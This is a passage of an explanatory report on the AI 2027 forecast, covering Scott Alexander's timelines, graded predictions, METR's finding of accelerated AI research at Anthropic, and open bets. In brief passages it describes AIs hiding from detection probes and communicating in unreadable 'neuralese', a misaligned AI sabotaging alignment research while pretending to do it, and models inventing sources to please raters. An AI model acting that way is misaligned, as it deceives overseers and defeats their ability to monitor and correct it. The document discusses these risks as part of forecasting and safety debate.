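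For Alexander, the most important technical choice in the story is whether AIs think and talk to each other in neuralese. If they keep to English, a weaker model that is too simple to plot can read their messages and raise the alarm. He hoped that real researchers facing this choice would remember it as the one that doomed humanity in AI 2027, though he allowed that a similarly simple model might learn to translate neuralese. By June 2026, the story he considered most likely depended less on readable language, though that would still help, and more on probes like the ones that raise suspicions about Agent-4. In that story, some AIs learn to hide from the probes, but the probes narrowly succeed.

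Alexander openly doubted how fast AI could transform industry. The team's historical model was Willow Run, the American bomber factory Ford built in the Second World War. It was producing a bomber an hour three years after the government asked for it, and the scenario supposes that superintelligence could manage a similar conversion in one year. Alexander had defended this estimate to Patel, who guessed that robots could not sustain an economy without humans until about 2040. But on Astral Codex Ten he objected to it, while admitting that he had only "vague heuristics" to set against his colleagues' work.

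### The people on the inside

In his most disputed takeaway, Alexander argued on Astral Codex Ten that if events move as fast as in the scenario, there will be no time for a mass movement or even legislation. Safety would then depend on a company's leaders, its alignment team and how loudly ordinary employees complain. He therefore opposed campaigns urging safety-minded people to quit AI companies, and wondered whether more of them should join. He said he had not checked this with experts. He also wanted companies to publish their safety cases, so that hundreds of people could examine them instead of tens.

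He returned to the subject in autumn 2026 in an essay, *Against SURA*. SURA is his abbreviation for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", the view that safety-minded companies should stop building advanced AI whatever their rivals do, and that their employees should quit. According to the summary by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander's first preference is a global pause, but he thinks it probably won't happen. Without one, he argues, survival depends on having leading companies that take alignment seriously, and SURA would give up that chance.

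Mowshowitz agrees that many of the good outcomes come without a pause and calls this Alexander's best point, but he expects that reasonable calls to stop will help whether or not a pause happens. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum and has admired Alexander since his teens, is harsher. In Vitalik (2026), *Contra Scott on SURA*, he compares Alexander's fallback plan to a crude call for American dominance. He writes that the tone is very different, but that in both plans the "good guys" hurry to build a dangerous technology before the bad guys do.

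*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) makes the strongest objection. A company could pause alone, move its staff to alignment research and products, and resume training if nobody followed. Nobody would have to quit, so the company would keep the insiders Alexander wants to protect. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply to Buterin, which suggests that Alexander's view is fairly close to Irving's. If governments won't agree to a pause, Alexander's second choice is for the most safety-minded companies to arrange one among themselves. He and Irving still differ on whether one company should pause before the others.

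### His own dates

Alexander set out his views in June 2026 in *My AI Opinions*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, because he was tired of people misstating them. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Each of the other rows in this table gives the time from AGI to a later event.

| Event | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | by 2027 | by 2034 | by 2045 |
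| AI obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | within 1 year | within 4 years | within 10 years |
| AI actually doing half of knowledge-work jobs | within 3 years | within 10 years | not given |
| AI that could produce a century of new technology in a year | within 2 years | within 10 years | within 50 years |
| Humans could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them | within 3 years | within 10 years | within 50 years |

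Alexander expects AI to outdo the best humans before human-level AI has spread through the economy. He bases his estimate for that spread on the personal computer, which took about 20 years to reach most jobs after it became invaluable for them. He halved that to about 10 years because AI has spread faster so far. AI might also do much of its own installation, replacing the IT department a company would otherwise have to hire. He thinks the spread could take longer, mainly because of regulation.

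In the single course of events Alexander considers most likely, AGI arrives in 2031. AI takes over more than half of jobs by the late 2030s, when the century-in-a-year kind of superintelligence also appears, and humans lose the ability to stop AI around then or in the early 2040s. AI 2027 puts both superintelligence and the loss of control around December 2027, about ten years earlier than Alexander does, and most of the extra time in his forecast comes after AGI.

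The dates are for somewhat different milestones. Alexander's AGI needs to handle only 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and his "superhuman" AI can be several systems, such as one better than Einstein at physics and another better than Mozart at music. The scenario's superintelligence is a single AI that is superhuman at everything. The team's later forecasts often concern an even narrower milestone. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median of mid-2028 is for the automated coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. Comparing that date directly with Alexander's 2034 would exaggerate their disagreement.

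In a footnote to the Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander adds that his dates assume no catastrophe, such as a nuclear war, and no international pause on AI research. Elsewhere in the post he gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause before humans lose the ability to stop AI. If he allowed for a pause, his dates would presumably be later.

In another footnote, he says he has not changed his mind since AI 2027, citing the 20% remark from the podcast and his launch essay. That is mostly fair, but 2034 is a little late for the "early 2030s" in that essay.

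### Why he sided with Lifland

Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that he mostly deferred to the AI Futures Project's current timelines but preferred Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's. He agreed with Lifland more in conversation, and he could not entirely follow Kokotajlo's argument that a shortage of computing power would not slow algorithmic progress. He called his remaining reasons "cowardly", meaning that he gave some weight to what other smart people believed even when their arguments hadn't persuaded him.

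The admission about computing power matters because the whole takeoff depends on that argument, which Alexander himself had made in his 2025 takeaways. A year later he called the pace of AI self-improvement one of the biggest blank spots in his model. He wrote that it could fizzle out for lack of computing power or "go vertical".

He has also been the most optimistic member of the team about survival. On the podcast, Kokotajlo put the chance of catastrophe at 70% and Alexander at about 20%. He told Patel that smarter models will misunderstand their training less often, but that this won't help if the training rewards the wrong thing. If human raters prefer answers with sources and never check them, a model learns to invent sources. Still, he wasn't convinced that training for success would always override training for good behaviour.

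In June 2026 he kept his 20% estimate, now defined as the chance that the first AIs humans can't stop will want to eliminate humanity. He would put it at 50% if companies did only as much safety work as ordinary business incentives encourage. He hopes that an AI no smarter than the best human researchers could solve alignment if a company ran millions of copies of it, and that such an AI will arrive before humans lose control. A misaligned AI might pretend to do the research while sabotaging it, but he thinks humans could plausibly catch that.

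Alexander's 20% covers only the chance that AI eliminates humanity. If it does not, he gives a 30% chance on Astral Codex Ten that something else permanently ruins humanity's prospects, such as a dictatorship or a nuclear war on the way to superintelligence. That adds 24 percentage points (30% of the remaining 80%), bringing his total for terrible outcomes to 44%. He concedes that his optimism about alignment probably comes from not understanding the techniques well enough to see their flaws.

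His June dates are already somewhat out of date. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their forecast for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027, after new evidence about the pace of research at Anthropic. The later dates that Alexander had borrowed from Lifland therefore no longer reflect Lifland's view.

Nine days later, Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, wrote that the best human and AI forecasters had underestimated AI progress every year. That summer they had given only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, in 2026. He had made the same complaint to Patel in 2025. That complaint is hard to reconcile with leaning towards later dates out of respect for other people's caution.

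## How the dated predictions compare with events so far

By the team's own count, AI progress in 2025 and the first half of 2026 was 65% to 90% as fast as in AI 2027. In November 2026, evidence from inside Anthropic suggested that AI was already speeding up research more than it does at that point in the scenario.

### How the team graded 2025

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated a pace of progress for each measurable prediction by dividing the speed of real progress by the speed in the scenario. If a change takes six months in the scenario and nine months in reality, the pace is 6 ÷ 9, or about 67%. Their overall figure, published in February 2026, was about 65%.

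| Measure | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue (the latest month times 12) | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Valuation of the leading company | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | two versions of the curve | 1.04x or 0.66x |
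| Speed-up of AI research from AI | 1.9x by the end of 2026 | behind pace |
| Computing power | steady growth | mostly on pace |

There are two results for time horizons because the team mistakenly published a graph in April 2025 with a curve that its model had not produced. Real time horizons grew at 0.66 times the pace of that curve, but at 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. The 1.04 figure is a better test of the model, but 0.66 is the fairer grade for the public prediction, since readers had only the graph.

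The research speed-up from AI fell behind the prediction partly because the team now thinks AI helped researchers less in early 2025 than it had assumed. Its estimate for the end of 2025 is therefore close to its original estimate for the start of the story. Among the predictions about computing power, the one in doubt is the size of the largest single training run. Lifland and Kokotajlo guess that no company had done one much bigger than GPT-4.5's, but they are very unsure because companies reveal so little.

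Seven of the 15 predictions are about computing power. If every prediction counts equally, the mean pace is 75% and the median 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within each category first, because they think the harder question is what AI can do with a given amount of computing power. This seems right, and averaging this way gave them a lower figure. In July 2026 they added that the overall pace was about 75% based on newer data. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) widened this to 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

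The authors graded their own predictions. They chose what to count and how to weight it, and they judged most of the vaguer passages to be on pace. Some of those passages were easy to get right, such as the description of how companies train a chatbot, which was already true in April 2025. However, they published their spreadsheet and flagged a possible miss. The scenario has no incidents in late 2025 as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, but in July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", only partly because users had prompted it.

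A survey of 421 forecasters, analysed by Epoch AI, covered five benchmarks. The median forecast was too high only on SWE-bench Verified, where it was 88% by the end of 2025 and the best score was 81%. On Cybench, a hacking test, the median forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. The AI 2027 team's worst miss was therefore on a test where others also overestimated progress, and different benchmarks might have given the team a better grade. The AI Futures Project helped write the analysis, so the survey is not a fully independent check.

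### What a 65% pace does to 2027

AI 2027 came out in early April 2025, and its takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence runs from the start to the end of 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 and 33 months become about 32 and 51 (dividing each by 0.65), so the takeoff would run from about December 2027 to the middle of 2029. At 75%, it would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028.

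Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, so they moved the takeoff later still, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The simple calculation also assumes that events will keep moving at the same fraction of the scenario's speed. That assumption is weak because progress in the scenario speeds up many times over, and a pace measured mostly before the speed-up is weak evidence about the pace during it.

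### The predictions for the end of 2026

AI companies' revenue has grown faster than AI 2027 predicted. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $55 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, points out that the scenario's figure for September is $38 billion, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, also guessed too low, expecting OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of the year. The two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

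AI 2027 predicts a valuation of $2.5 trillion. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, less than a sixth of that. The company has since filed to list its shares, and a stock market price would be a much better test than a funding round.

Time horizons look far behind the scenario. A typical run of the team's 2025 model that matches the scenario has an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks (120 hours) by the end of 2026. According to Todd, the best model reached three hours in April, and his forecast of six hours by the end of the year seemed on track. Going from 6 to 120 hours takes a little over four doublings, or about a year and a half at the doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months that AI Futures Project members estimated in April. The 1.04x grade for 2025 didn't last because the modelled curve steepens in 2026 and the real one hasn't kept up.

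The scenario's 1.9x research speed-up is hard to compare with the evidence because it refers to the pace of algorithmic progress, which also depends on computing power for experiments, while the available figures are about people's work. In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers said that AI tools had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times. They put the figure at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold coding speed-up in April. METR's own experiments found only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought this was too low because people who rely on AI were less willing to take part.

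The scenario also includes turmoil in the job market for junior programmers and a protest by 10,000 people in Washington. Todd wrote in October that AI had not yet had large effects on employment or GDP. That is evidence against broad disruption, but a bad year for young programmers would barely show in national figures. In the scenario, the protest comes at the very end of 2026, so its deadline has not quite passed.

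### Where the plot has held up

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), liked AI 2027 but listed, month by month, what he thought would go differently. Three of his objections in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* can now be partly tested.

Harms thought it was a mistake for the scenario to have one leading company with its rivals at least three months behind. He was right. Lifland and Kokotajlo conceded in February that the lead among the top American companies was more like zero to two months. In September Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 53 on a broad index of AI ability, up from 30 for Google's previous large model and level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The AI Futures Project had replied to Harms that an intelligence explosion would turn even a small lead into a big gap in ability. That could still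 happen, but in the slowdown ending OpenBrain can pause because its American rivals are well behind, and no company has that large a lead today.

Harms also doubted that China would feel itself falling behind and suddenly "wake up" in mid-2026. He expected it to build more datacentres and be content to follow closely. Chinese models trail the best public ones by some months, which fits his description fairly well. Moonshot was still releasing its own models in October 2026, which suggests that the state had not begun to merge its AI companies into one. Harms's doubt that China would steal a model's weights by February 2027 is still untested.

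His third objection was that companies would release their strong models instead of keeping them secret, because they need to attract staff and investors. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview but released a model of the same class two months later, which supports Harms. But the leading companies also use stronger models internally, which supports the scenario. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. The acceleration is clear only when the internal models are included.

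### Later, then sooner

During 2025, the team pushed its forecasts later. By August, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2029. In 2026, the team moved its forecasts earlier, as these medians for the automated coder show.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

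In April the AI Futures Project gave several reasons, including faster growth in time horizons on an updated version of METR's test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one.

In August Lifland and colleagues added a method that doesn't use time horizons. It assumes that the gain in coding speed from AI, meaning the speed-up minus 1, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the current speed-up at 2x and the level needed for an automated coder at 20x, so the gain had to grow from 1 to 19, which is just over four doublings. He estimated five months for each doubling, so they would take about 21 months and end in May 2028. The team also added a method based on revenue. The time-horizon, speed-up and revenue methods gave fairly similar dates, which the team found mildly reassuring.

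Three months later the team made a much larger change, mainly because of one report.

### METR's visit to Anthropic

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

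The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores since October 2025 rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different analysis choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

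METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. The 80% figure is the weakest part of the public case. Faster progress can have other causes, and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already linked an earlier acceleration to reasoning models, which generate long chains of reasoning before answering. METR may well have good grounds for its guess, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take the number largely on trust.

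Even a doubling of the pace of AI progress would mean that AI is speeding up researchers' work far more than twofold. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this report, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Part of AI progress comes from growth in training compute, which AI has not sped up much, so algorithmic progress must go perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and if labour and experiments matter equally, their work has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so she estimates about ten times, while stressing how uncertain this is. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve.

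### Five months ahead?

If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's 1.9x, then AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). This matches the 1.7x that Lifland and colleagues used in November. In their reading of the scenario, AI does not speed up progress that much until about five months later, in spring 2027.

This can be true even though benchmark scores rose more slowly than the scenario predicted. The February grades mostly compare test scores, money and computing power in 2025, while the 1.7x figure is about how much AI helps research in autumn 2026. Lifland and colleagues think each extra point on the capability index now speeds up research more than it used to. If so, real models can score lower on benchmarks than the scenario's models and still be more useful to AI developers.

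The five-month estimate is sensitive to the method and data used, though. AI 2027 treats about half of progress as algorithmic, so a 1.7x overall acceleration corresponds to an R&D progress multiplier of 2.4 (0.5 × 2.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.7). In the scenario, the multiplier is 1.9 at the end of 2026 and 3 in January 2027, which makes the lead about two months. METR's 1.4x estimate, which includes other companies' models, gives an AI-driven acceleration of 1.3x and a multiplier of about 1.6, which would put reality slightly behind the scenario.

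Despite this, everyone on the team thought in November that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. In August even Kokotajlo had expected one only around the end of 2028. The team also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their simpler extrapolations put the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028, and their main model gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate.

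Less than three months earlier, the team's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of AI speeding up progress this much by November at under 4%. A surprise that large is a reason to doubt both the model, as the team does, and the measurement. Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worried that some people were overreacting.

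By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) reported no significant speed-up in the company's own AI progress.

Google's report suggests that Anthropic's acceleration may not be typical of the leading companies. It doesn't refute METR's report, since Google and Anthropic may use AI and measure progress differently. And the scenario requires only one company to accelerate.

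### Bets that are still open

In spring 2025 the AI Futures Project invited sceptics to bet against it and soon announced two bets. In one, Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that no AI would reach the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028. Guillermo Rauch will judge. Basch looked likely to win under Lifland's August forecast, but if the November forecast is right, he will probably lose a year before the deadline.

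Jan Kulveit bet that AI 2027 will turn out less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 post. The judges, who may include Mowshowitz, the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and the three best AIs of the day, will decide based on events up to April 2028. Kulveit pays $800 if he loses and gets $100 if he wins, so the team breaks even if its chance of winning is one in nine. The post announcing the bet includes the complaint that even at these odds the team is "basically giving money away to Jan".

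The team also predicted that only 4% of Americans would name AI in 2027 when Gallup asked them for the country's most important problem, even with autonomous hacker AIs in existence. It argued that companies would keep the most frightening abilities secret and that it is hard for an issue to score highly in the poll, since climate change had recently reached only 1%. In the story the figure reaches 20% in October 2027, after the leak about Agent-4, so the 4% presumably applies to the months before. According to Epoch AI, about 0.6% of Americans named computers or technology at the end of 2025, while the median forecaster in its survey had expected 2%.
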